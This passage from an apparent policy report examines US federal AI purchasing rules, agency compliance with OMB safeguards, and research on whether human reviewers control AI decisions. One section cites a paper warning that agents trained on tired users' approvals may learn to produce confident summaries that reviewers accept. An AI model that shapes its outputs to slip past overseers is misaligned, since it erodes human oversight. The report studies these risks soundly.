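The clause applies only if the government is buying a system in which LLM functionality is a "material feature" and government data is "submitted directly to or produced by the LLM". Mondaq describes two exclusions, one for products in which the LLM is merely incidental and one for a contractor's own internal systems that the government neither buys nor accesses. When an exclusion applies, the clause is "self-deleting", meaning that it has no effect even if it is printed in the contract, unless a contracting officer specifies otherwise.

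Neither part of the test depends on what the system decides. An LLM that drafts a newsletter from agency documents can be covered, although nobody's rights depend on the newsletter. The fraud model that scores claims from 0 to 100 is not covered, because it generates no language, even if its score stops someone's payments. For that model, the agency must rely on M-25-22 and write its own oversight terms. The clause also applies only to GSA's procurements and the contracts GSA runs for others, so an agency that buys an LLM under its own contract does not get the wording automatically.

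Contractors' internal use of AI matters more for human control than the exclusion's wording suggests. Suppose the agency hires a firm to read medical files and write recommendations, and the firm has an LLM draft them. Because the agency is buying a review service and never logs in to the model, the firm would have a good argument that the clause does not apply, even though the LLM is doing much the same work as the system the agency might have bought. The caseworker could then approve a recommendation believing that a medical reviewer had written it.

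At one stage, the clause looked likely to cover this kind of use. The law firm Jones Walker called it "the sleeper issue" in the June draft, because the clause might have applied to any contractor whose internal tools handled government data. There were practical reasons to exclude it. A company that sells sensors might use an LLM to tidy up its progress reports, and giving the government a way to intervene in that seems pointless. But the final exclusion depends on whether the agency receives or accesses the tool, and a tool can shape a benefits decision even if the agency does neither.

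OMB leaves a similar gap because M-25-22 does not govern AI that a contractor uses incidentally and by its own choice. OMB does ask agencies to decide whether a solicitation should require contractors to disclose their use of AI, so an agency that anticipates the problem can close part of the gap. With disclosure, the caseworker would at least know what she was reading, but she would still have no control over the software.

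### The vendor's own suppliers

The firm that signs the contract often did not make the model. One company may develop it, a second host it and a third build it into the product the agency sees. In June, GSA proposed to deal with this by defining four roles in the supply chain and writing a companion clause for each. Contractors would have had to collect attestations from the companies in those roles.

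The final flow-down provision requires contractors to pass on the applicable terms to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI, to the extent that they handle government data. Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia had asked for something close to this over the summer, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," FedScoop reported.

Which companies the terms bind depends on how the contractor obtains its model. If a subcontractor hosts the model and receives the agency's prompts, it handles government data, and the applicable terms flow down to it. If the contractor downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy, and runs it on its own servers, the developer never sees the data and takes on no duties under the flow-down. The contractor must still give the government the means of oversight and the summary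 of steps, and it may have to produce both without any commitments from the developer.

Even with a flow-down, the contractor depends on its suppliers. Legal 500 notes that the contractor may need the model provider to tell it about system changes and incidents before it can tell the government. The final clause still refers to the four roles from the June draft without defining them, and Mondaq considered it unclear whether GSA would issue revised companion clauses.

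### A hold button that nobody presses

Suppose the agency buys an LLM system to review disability benefits and lets it stop payments. The vendor supplies a screen that lists each proposed termination, with a summary of the steps behind it and a button to hold the case. The agency can also set the system to wait for approval before it acts. The vendor demonstrates all this, trains the supervisors and hands over the manual.

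For the first month, the agency requires approval. Then the backlog grows, and a manager switches the system to automatic. Supervisors are supposed to check the list each morning, but they have other work, and by the third month nobody opens it. The system misreads the man's file and stops his benefit, although the hold button has worked the whole time.

The vendor has met the oversight term by supplying a reasonable means for a person to intervene, which the government chose not to use. Legal 500 makes the general point that the clause covers the delivery of AI models, not their use. The agency may well have broken OMB's rule that oversight be suitable for a high-impact use, but that would be a matter between the agency and OMB. The man cannot enforce the memorandum because it gives the public no rights.

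Now suppose the supervisors check every case, but an update breaks the hold button and payments stop anyway. This time the agency has a complaint against the vendor. The vendor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of learning of it, and the agency can suspend the system while the vendor repairs it. The contract is more useful here than in the first case, where it only ensured that the supervisors had a button they neglected to use.

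### Whether contracts are the right tool

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law, objects that contracts are a poor way to regulate AI because public buyers then have to do a regulator's job. They have to decide what a safe system needs, write it into terms that a vendor can't easily escape, and check that the vendor delivers. Many lack the expertise, so they depend on vendors to tell them what is possible and whether the product does it. Vendors can then shape the standards meant to bind them.

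Much in the US rules supports this objection. OMB lets vendors run the tests of their own products. Vendors also choose what to record, which limits what a caseworker can see in the summary of steps, and the phrase "commercially reasonable" makes it easier for them to defend whatever they already sell. GSA narrowed the clause twice after criticism from industry. Some of that criticism was sound, and the March draft was too broad to be workable. But people who depend on benefits had much less at stake in the details of a software contract than the firms selling the software did, and probably much less time to read them.

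Individual buyers can draw on shared contract language and expertise. GSA drafted one clause for many purchases, so a contracting officer who could not have written an oversight term can insert one. According to Mondaq, the clause also overrides the vendor's commercial agreements, so the officer does not have to argue over the vendor's standard terms. M-25-22 requires agencies to bring together officials from different fields to plan a purchase. It also directs OMB to write guides for particular types of AI and GSA to run a shared collection of resources, which may include standard contract language.

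A contract can also help a buyer with very little expertise. In the Texas teachers' case, a contractual right to the information would have been enough, because an outside expert could then have checked the scores.

A standard GSA clause works well for logs, notices and the right to suspend, because those terms can be much the same in every contract. It cannot settle how much oversight a particular use needs, because that depends on things such as how many medical files a caseworker has to read in a day and how long a claimant can manage without a payment. Before signing, staff at the purchasing agency have to know those facts and describe the use precisely enough for the vendor to build for it.

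## What US agencies did with the rules

Most public evidence on whether agencies follow OMB's rules comes from the agencies themselves. Nearly all of them must publish a yearly list of their AI uses, called a use case inventory, that identifies high-impact uses and reports on the safeguards for those already deployed. These inventories only partly support the third premise, that agencies apply the safeguards to the systems they run. Some agencies applied them, and a few say they shut systems down. But in spring 2026, most deployed high-impact uses still lacked some of the required information, and agencies had stopped classifying other uses as high-impact, sometimes without giving a reason.

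### Extensions in 2024

The 2024 inventory listed 2,133 AI uses from 41 agencies, according to FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. Agencies classed about 16% of them as rights-impacting or safety-impacting, which at the time triggered extra safeguards. An early version of the inventory, which lacked some large departments, listed 227 such uses. The safeguards were due on December 1, 2024, but 206 of the 227 uses received extensions of up to a year, as MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1,700* reported. Agencies most often wanted more time for independent evaluations, reducing emerging risks and the impact assessment.

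Some agencies knew very little about the AI systems they were running. Commercial vendors alone had developed more than half of the 227 systems, according to Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems*. Agencies had no access to the source code for at least 105 systems. For at least 25, they reported that no documentation existed on the quality or intended use of the data behind the system. An impact assessment has to cover the quality of that data, so these agencies could not have completed one properly without going back to the vendor.

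The longest extensions would have run out in December 2025. By then OMB had replaced the memorandum and set a new deadline of April 3, 2026, sixteen months after the original one.

### What agencies called high-impact in 2025

The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the growth at 69%, while Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts it at 105% because it measures from the early 2024 count. Some of the growth comes from fuller reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mainly because the agency began including research projects, it told FedScoop for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

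Agencies classed 445 uses, or 12%, as high-impact. The share varies widely between agencies, according to the counts in AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a third-party register based on OMB's data file.

| Agency | All uses | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs (VA) | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security (DHS) | 238 | 55 | 23% |
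| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |

The percentages depend partly on how many trivial uses an agency lists. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report common office uses together, such as sorting email or summarizing a long report, unless a use is high-impact. Brookings found that some agencies still listed statistical programming languages as separate AI uses, occasionally more than once. Listing trivial uses can lower the high-impact share, but it doesn't explain why HHS found only two high-impact uses in total. OMB's definition of high-impact AI expressly covers effects on human health and safety, and most of HHS's work concerns health and safety.

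Both of the HHS uses were still in pre-deployment, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*. So by its own account, HHS, which had the longest inventory of any department, had no deployed system to bring into compliance by April.

A high count is also hard to interpret. VA's high-impact list includes a voice bot for its call centers and software that summarizes clinical data, so VA may classify more cautiously than other departments. Justice lists many high-impact uses but describes some of its AI too briefly for an outsider to judge. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found an FBI tool whose output the department described only as "text".

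### The deadline of April 3, 2026

By that date, agencies had to document the minimum practices for each high-impact use or stop using it. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and checked the answers against their inventories.

The Department of Labor said it had put all the practices in place and had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet them. Its inventory lists one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help review colonoscopy results and breast exams. It retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment, so the requirements no longer applied to them.

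NASA said that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that it was still developing the monitoring and had not completed the independent review. The State Department said it had decommissioned nothing, although its inventory showed that it had retired one high-impact pilot. The inventory had no information about an appeal process for either of the department's two remaining high-impact uses.

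Other agencies reclassified some uses as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with both deployed high-impact uses in its April update, which were versions of Microsoft's Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did it with a records management system. The EPA's one deployed high-impact use still did not meet all the requirements, so OMB's rules required the agency to switch it off or grant a waiver. The agency told FedScoop it was still confirming the status of its systems.

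At least some of this relabeling was probably right. Copilot is a general office assistant, and it is hard to see why anyone had called it high-impact unless the laboratory's staff were using it to make important decisions about people or safety.

Transportation, Commerce, HHS, Justice and DHS had neither posted an update nor replied to FedScoop. They may have documented the practices internally, but OMB had also told agencies to update their public inventories to reflect compliance. Justice and DHS have the most high-impact uses after VA. One DHS use is Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph a person and check the face against a database. DHS had been operating under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, though agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

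Hardly any agencies used waivers. FedScoop found one, in which the Department of Energy waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so the tool presumably did not need a waiver.

Agencies have a reason to prefer reclassification, since it removes all seven practices at once and involves less reporting to OMB than a waiver.

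### Homeland Security's revisions in July

DHS updated its inventory in July, three months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* compared the update with the January version and found changes in both directions.

Customs and Border Protection (CBP) downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers without giving a reason, and erased the safeguard entries it had filled in. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) said this was possibly "the most troubling entry in the set". DHS handled another downgrade better by giving a reason that readers can assess. It said that a database for screening visa applications works as an advanced search function and that its outputs are not a principal basis for any decision. That is open to doubt, since the tool also uses facial recognition to detect fraud.

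Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved its license plate reader back to pilot status, again without giving a reason. According to DHS, the tool had been in operation since September 2025. The safeguard entries, all of which had been marked "in-progress", disappeared. It is unclear how a tool that had been running for ten months met OMB's limits on the scale and duration of exempt pilots.

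In January, the inventory listed another ICE tool, a translation system for immigration interviews, as pre-deployment, so ICE did not have to report on its safeguards. In the July version, DHS says the system had been in use since June 2025. DHS now describes the system's risks and the steps taken to reduce them, but for about a year the inventory did not show that ICE was using it.

The Transportation Security Administration reclassified one screening tool as high-impact and added information on its safeguards. It marked the appeal process as not applicable. Bowman disagreed because he thought the tool could lead to someone being detained or prevented from traveling.

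ICE also retired two high-impact tools. One screened résumés. The other, the "Hurricane Score", had been in use since 2019. It rated, on a scale of one to five, how likely people living in the community during their immigration cases were to disappear. It is unclear whether the safeguards contributed to either decision.

### How many uses report a fail-safe, an appeal or training

AI Analytics counted the answers on safeguards for all 445 high-impact uses in OMB's consolidated file. The three most directly relevant to human control are below.

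| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

Each blank answer covers one AI use, and many are legitimate because OMB requires answers only for fully deployed high-impact uses. AI Analytics is therefore misleading when it presents the blanks as silence from seven in ten agencies. The roughly 128 uses with an answer are more informative. Agencies report training in place for about 35% of them, a fail-safe for 29% and an appeal process for 13%.

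Even these figures are probably out of date for VA. The whole file lists 45 uses with training in place, yet VA alone has 90 deployed high-impact uses and says all of them comply. OMB last updated the file on April 14, according to Government Executive, so it may not include what VA added that month, or some of VA's answers may not be a plain yes. The file therefore cannot provide an exact count for deployed uses.

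Brookings looked only at deployed high-impact uses and found that more than 85% lacked some required information about safeguards. It counted "in progress" as lacking, which seems fair for a system already running.

A yes on the form is also weak evidence of human control. OMB asks whether the use has "an appropriate fail-safe", but not what it is or whether anyone has ever used it. An agency could truthfully answer yes if its benefits software had a hold button that nobody had ever pressed. The 34 uses for which an appeal is "not applicable" also need a closer look. "Not applicable" makes sense for software that removes names from documents, which makes no decisions about people, but not for software that affects whether a person may board a plane.

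### OMB's response

OMB can ask agencies for proof of compliance during periodic accountability reviews, through the inventory, or whenever it chooses. The passage that sets the deadline includes no penalty for an agency that keeps running a noncompliant use. As of early October 2026, OMB is not known to have sanctioned any agency over the deadline or ordered one to switch a system off. The main public consequence for agencies that missed the deadline was an unflattering article in FedScoop, though OMB may have put pressure on agencies privately.

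Agencies complied poorly with federal AI rules even before this memorandum. *Who Governs Government AI* (Langevin, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under the main federal AI authorities of the time. GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in the AI inventories of 15 of 20 agencies for fiscal year 2022. More recently, it found that the Small Business Administration had published no inventory from 2021 through 2024 (MeriTalk, *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*). GAO recommended that the agency write procedures for its reporting, and the agency agreed.

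### The personnel office's guidance on hiring

OPM's August 2026 hiring memorandum will probably lower the next count because it puts many common uses outside the category. OPM consulted OMB, but the memorandum says its assessments are not official OMB determinations, and each agency still has to make its own.

The conditions are stricter than the main conclusion suggests. When software screens résumés, the official must review the whole application and justify the decision from it, so that she would reach the same result from the source documents. When software makes recommendations on candidates, the official must record her independent conclusion in the file. Even software that scores and ranks people can fall outside the category, provided an official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers.

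It is doubtful whether agencies can meet these conditions and also cut the average time to hire from 87 days to 80, as OPM wants. A summary saves an official less time if they still read every application in full.

OPM also supplies a template for the finding that a use is not high-impact, with blanks for the tool and the workflow. An agency using it is asked to provide specific facts and commits to revisiting the finding if tests or audits show that the review is not working as described. But the template cannot ensure that the agency's description is true.

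### Why some counts are so low

An agency may report few high-impact uses because it has few risky systems, because its officials honestly read "a principal basis" narrowly, or because they want to avoid the safeguards.

NASA makes a plausible case that it has few risky systems. It told FedScoop that strict standards for human spaceflight keep most of its AI in research, and that it had examined three possible high-impact uses and concluded that none qualified. HHS is less convincing. One of its planned tools would read essays from applicants for health service scholarships and "do the first cut at scoring". The department did not list this use even as presumed high-impact, although an applicant could lose a scholarship because of a low first score.

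There is good evidence that agencies honestly disagreed over the wording. Brookings found that ICE marked uses as not high-impact when the output was not the "principal basis" for a decision, while CBP, in the same department, kept the high-impact label on uses whose output was not the "sole basis" for one. Two offices at the Justice Department gave different labels to what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. OPM's complaint that agencies were too cautious about hiring also suggests that agencies err toward too much caution as well as too little.

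Brookings could match just over 1,000 AI uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that had a risk label in 2024, 175 were still high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Eight uses gained the label. If agencies had been trying to empty the high-impact category, they would probably have removed many more than 32 uses.

In more than half of the downgrades, the stated reason was that the AI did not form "the principal basis" for a decision. OMB wrote "a principal basis", so if officials replaced "a" with "the", as Brookings did, they applied a narrower test than OMB's. Friedler suggested to FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is "part of the decision-making process". That test would be clearer, but it would also cover many harmless tools.

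The evidence that ICE and CBP were trying to avoid the rules is mostly timing and missing explanations, and it doesn't prove a motive for either agency. ICE changed its license plate reader to a pilot after the deadline, when the safeguards were unfinished, and gave no reason. The evidence is weaker for CBP's traveler tool because CBP had already filled in the safeguard entries, though downgrading the tool did free CBP from continuing duties such as monitoring.

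Better evidence could come from reviewing the 110 uses in the 2025 inventory that agencies first presumed were high-impact and then determined were not. An outside reviewer, such as GAO or an inspector general, could take a random sample and have several people classify each use from the full file, without seeing the agency's answer. If they mostly agreed with the agency, it probably does have few risky systems. If they disagreed with one another, OMB's wording would be the likely problem. If they agreed that a use was high-impact, and the agency's downgrades were concentrated among systems with unfinished safeguards, avoidance would become the better explanation.

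Records of individual cases would also help, because they could show how often officials depart from the software's recommendation and whether they open the source documents before deciding. If agencies follow OPM's conditions, they should produce some of these records for hiring.

An auditor would also need to know whether the system changed when its label did. In 2024, HHS had a tool that reviewed reports about the safety of children released from its care and recommended which to handle first. HHS classed that tool as needing extra safeguards. The 2025 inventory lists a very similar tool, which HHS says only extracts data and checks that the forms are complete. If staff are no longer told which reports to handle first, the new label may well be right. If they still are, HHS has changed only the description, and software that it no longer has to test or monitor under OMB's rules could delay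 the response to a child's case.

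## Whether a required human reviewer keeps control

The fourth premise, that required review keeps people in control, assumes that reviewers can disagree with the system and will do so when it is wrong. A rule can fairly easily ensure that they can disagree. Research on professionals suggests that whether they do so when the system is wrong depends heavily on the setting, particularly on whether they have information the software lacks.

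### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but he argues that the evidence suggests they can't. One reason is that reviewers are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through, he told the Financial Times (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

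Green then argues that a requirement people cannot fulfill does harm, because it makes flawed software easier to adopt. An agency would struggle to defend buying a system that often ends disability benefits by mistake. Promising that a caseworker will check every case makes the purchase easier to defend, even though it doesn't fix the system.

When the system misreads a man's file and the caseworker approves the result, she is the easiest person to blame. Her signature is on the decision, the vendor can reply that its product only makes recommendations, and the agency can reply that its staff should have caught the error. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a condition called tracing, which requires that a system's behavior be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. A caseworker without time to read the file does not meet that condition.

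One objection is that even a poor reviewer catches some errors, so removing her would make matters worse. That is true if the agency would use the software anyway. But if the promise of review persuaded the agency to buy the software, the fair comparison is with not buying it. The White House is pressing agencies to adopt AI faster, so many would probably buy either way, which weakens this part of Green's argument for US agencies today. It doesn't affect the first part, about whether reviewers can do the job.

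Green proposes to replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency could still use human reviewers, but it would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

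OMB's impact assessment covers some of Green's first stage, but OMB does not ask for evidence that the chosen oversight works or require public approval. Applying his second stage to all 445 uses that agencies classed as high-impact in 2025 would be slow. His first stage would be much easier to add to a purchasing rule.

### How professionals handle advice from software

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether reviewers correct a biased system. In the� experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Of these, 460 worked without AI, 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477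 received recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favored men.

The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever AI they had, according to a conference summary by Gaudeul and colleagues. Those with the generic AI did so even though the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

With two applicants to choose from, 55% is close to chance, so the professionals were hardly following the software. But they did not give less weight to the worse advice. Pay may partly explain this, because participants earned more when their chosen applicant performed well, and the generic models predicted performance more accurately than the fair ones (about 92% against 85%). In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for clearer guidance on when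 to override. Switching to the fair AI reduced gender bias, which human review of the biased version had failed to do, but nationality bias remained. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

Reviewers can also overrule advice that was right. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial and could override an algorithm's recommendation. The data come from one US city and begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. All of the judges had enough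 control to change the outcome, but only a few used it well.

Laboratory results are also mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, cites an experiment by Green and Chen in which people who received algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports an experiment that is more worrying for oversight, in which Sele and Chugunova found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

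The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from a randomized trial at a child protection agency in the United States (Grimon and Mills 2025, *Better Together?*). The trial covered 4,681 observations. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted a child's risk of removal to foster care. They consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions.

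Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that the tool drew their attention to changes in a family's circumstances, which the score did not capture. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the workers and the algorithm together did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This estimate is less certain than the main result because, for legal and practical reasons, they had to model a group in which the algorithm decided instead of testing one.

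These workers had advantages that many reviewers lack. They knew the details of the new allegation, while the algorithm relied on past records. They discussed each case as a group, and nobody asked them to approve or reject a finished decision. A caseworker who works alone, with a recommendation to stop a benefit and the same file the system used, has much less to add.

Expertise seems to matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, or experts doing tasks outside their usual work. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did a familiar task. Thirteen studies is a small sample, and the bail judges were experts doing their own job, but the pattern fits the finding in the *International AI Safety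 Report 2026* (2026) that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

### When an agent produces more than people can read

In these studies, people received a score or a recommendation and made one decision. An AI agent, by contrast, may act faster than anyone can follow and ask for permission repeatedly. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this wears down the abilities people need to oversee it. Users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. Even experienced software developers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. If the agent's developers then train it on those approvals, it may learn to produce confident summaries that tired people accept.

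This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older forms of automation or from users' own accounts, so an agency can't use it to predict how fast its caseworkers would tire. But AI companies report the same problem, and their reports are somewhat more credible because they sell the agents. Anthropic and Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in responses to a US government consultation, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Microsoft argued that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person.

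Some agencies may lack the staff for human review. On October 21, 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference in Washington that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because, after cuts, "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wants AI agents to do the work and report back.

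Rojas would let agents run without a person only if they have "minimal privileges" and the agency has a strong risk management framework, an analysis of its networks and a buffer zone between them and outside systems. He also relies on continuous monitoring. These are sensible security measures that limit what an agent can reach, but they don't ensure that it decides correctly. An agent with permission to stop disability payments could stop the wrong person's payment without exceeding its privileges. Rojas was one official speaking at a conference, and his remarks don't establish that the department has removed reviewers from any high-impact use.

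Officials from other agencies described different approaches. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection supported keeping humans in the loop and said that whoever deploys AI, like someone who gives a child a gun, stays responsible for what happens. The National Nuclear Security Administration uses only specific models and monitors them continuously. The National Institutes of Health is building a system to apply its policies to the AI it deploys, and the State Department teaches new foreign service officers how they may and may not use AI. The last three agencies' measures can prevent some mistakes, but they do not replace a person checking individual decisions.

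Review can quickly become impossible, as an example with invented numbers shows. A benefits office has ten reviewers, who each spend six hours a day reading cases. Its staff prepare 180 cases a day, which leaves 20 minutes to review each one. The office then buys an agent that prepares six times as many cases, and later loses three reviewers to budget cuts. The remaining reviewers have about 2 minutes and 20 seconds per case.

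| | Before the agent | With the agent | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Cases per day | 180 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Cases per reviewer | 18 | 108 | about 154 |
| Minutes per case | 20 | 3.3 | 2.3 |

Before the office introduced the agent, a reviewer had 20 minutes per case, enough to properly read a medical file that takes 12 minutes. She no longer has time to do that, but she still approves every case, so the office can truthfully report that a person makes each decision. The office would need 60 reviewers to restore the original 20 minutes.

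The office could instead have its ten original reviewers carefully read a random sixth of the cases. If the agent gets 5% of cases wrong, it makes 54 mistakes a day, and about nine of them fall in the sample. Even if the reviewers catch all nine, about 45 people a day receive a wrong decision that nobody has reviewed. But sampling gives the office a reliable estimate of the agent's error rate, which a three-minute glance at every file would not.

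Microsoft's approach would do better if the agent tended to be uncertain when it was wrong. If it refers 180 cases that include 40 of the 54 mistakes, only 14 mistakes get through. However, an agent that has overlooked a specialist's report may be quite confident in its recommendation. Higher-impact cases are also hard to pick out in this office, because every case determines whether someone keeps a benefit.

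### What a purchasing rule could specify

Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, sort the terms a public buyer could demand into five groups: explanations, human oversight, users' competence and mental workload, traceability, and how predictably the system behaves as it changes. The oversight terms would specify which decisions a person must confirm, how staff can override or disable the system, where uncertain cases go, and who holds which powers. One sample clause requires that an operator can override every recommendation and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision. Abbasi and colleagues built the list from earlier research and have not yet tested it on real purchases.

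The US texts contain something from each group. The GSA clause covers means of oversight, a summary of steps, an audit trail and notice of model changes, at least for the language models within its scope, and OMB requires agencies to train operators. But the texts have gaps in the details that determine whether a reviewer can do her job.

| Specification | What a rule could require | In the US texts |
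|---|---|---|
| Time per case | A limit on cases per reviewer, based on timed trials with real files | No |
| Authority to overrule | A working override, and no penalty for using it | Partly: means of intervention, but no protection for the reviewer |
| Override and error rates | Regular checks of accepted and overruled cases | Partly: monitoring and an audit trail, but no such rates |
| Tested shutdown | Drills before launch and at set intervals | Partly: a right to suspend and a fail-safe where practicable, but no set drills |

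A vendor cannot control how many reviewers an agency employs, but its software can limit how many cases each reviewer receives. The contract could require the software to stop issuing recommendations once each reviewer has had 18 cases that day. In the invented office with its original ten reviewers, this would bring the total back to 180 cases a day, eliminating the gain in volume. The agency would then have to hire reviewers or decide openly that some cases will go without review.

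A reviewer's authority to overrule the system depends mostly on the agency. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding the system should not hurt the careers of staff whom managers judge on the number of cases they complete. Mitchell and colleagues add that the reviewer should not be someone who benefits from approval. They also suggest having her record her own view before she sees the system's recommendation, which makes the recommendation less likely to sway her and creates a record for auditors. The software would have to support that sequence, so the contract should require it.

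An agency can't tell from the override rate alone whether a reviewer is checking cases carefully. A reviewer who overrules 2% of cases may have excellent software or may have stopped reading, and most of the bail judges would have made better decisions by overruling less. The agency therefore needs a second person to recheck a sample of both accepted and overruled cases. It can also plant known errors among the recommendations, as Mitchell and colleagues propose, and count how many the reviewer catches. If she misses fifteen out of twenty, the agency has good reason to give her a break, retraining or fewer cases. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such testing is a form of workplace surveillance, and that staff may start trying to improve their scores instead of their reviews. For example, a reviewer whose manager wants more overrides can overrule a few cases at random.

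Testing the shutdown means switching the system off on an ordinary working day and seeing whether staff can carry on without it. They may have lost the skill, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the task unaided. The invented office could handle only 180 cases a day by hand, so each day without the agent would leave 900 people waiting. A manager who knows that will hesitate to switch the agent off, even if the off switch works.

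## Purchasing rules in other countries and in US states and cities

OMB lets each agency decide what a human reviewer does, while Canada's federal government decides part of this centrally. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, an administrative rule that binds departments, uses a questionnaire to assign each system one of four impact levels. For systems at the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The European Union has passed legislation instead, the UK relies mainly on data protection law, and many American cities send vendors a standard list of questions. These governments also differ in who can enforce the rules.

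### What Canada's directive covers

The directive took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems that departments developed or bought after April 1, 2020. The directive also applies to an older system once a department modifies it significantly, for instance by using it on a new group of clients. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, about 97 federal institutions count as departments for this purpose.

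The directive covers any system that makes an administrative decision about a client or helps an officer make one, no matter how much the officer relies on the output. An administrative decision is one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether they keep a disability benefit. The guide's examples include software that estimates the probability of fraud in a transaction, filters job applicants by résumé, or summarizes a client's information for the officer who decides eligibility. A US agency could keep any of these systems out of the high-impact category by finding that the output was not a principal basis for the decision.

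Canada also does not exempt pilot projects if their outputs contribute to decisions about real clients. The directive covers software that only applies rules written by people, if those rules replace someone's judgment. It does not cover a program that checks whether an applicant is 18 when a regulation sets that age.

The directive can work with such a broad scope because its lowest level carries few duties. In the 2023 version, a Level I system needed an impact assessment and a published explanation, but no notice to clients, outside review or staff training. A US agency that calls a use high-impact takes on all seven minimum practices at once. Canadian officials therefore have less reason than US officials to argue that a tool plays no part in a decision, although they may still argue about its level.

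The directive does not cover some important decisions. The Canada Revenue Agency, the national tax authority, is exempt because of its own statute. The Canadian Armed Forces are also exempt, although the Department of National Defence is covered. National security systems are exempt too, but the government asks departments that use them for administrative decisions to follow every requirement that would not harm national security.

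### How a questionnaire produces an impact level

Departments complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* when they begin designing a system and again before they put it into use. The tool has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 questions about what the department has done to reduce the risks, worth up to 77 points.

Suppose a department wants a system that reads medical files and decides whether disability benefits continue. The last column below gives invented scores for this system.

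| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Invented score |
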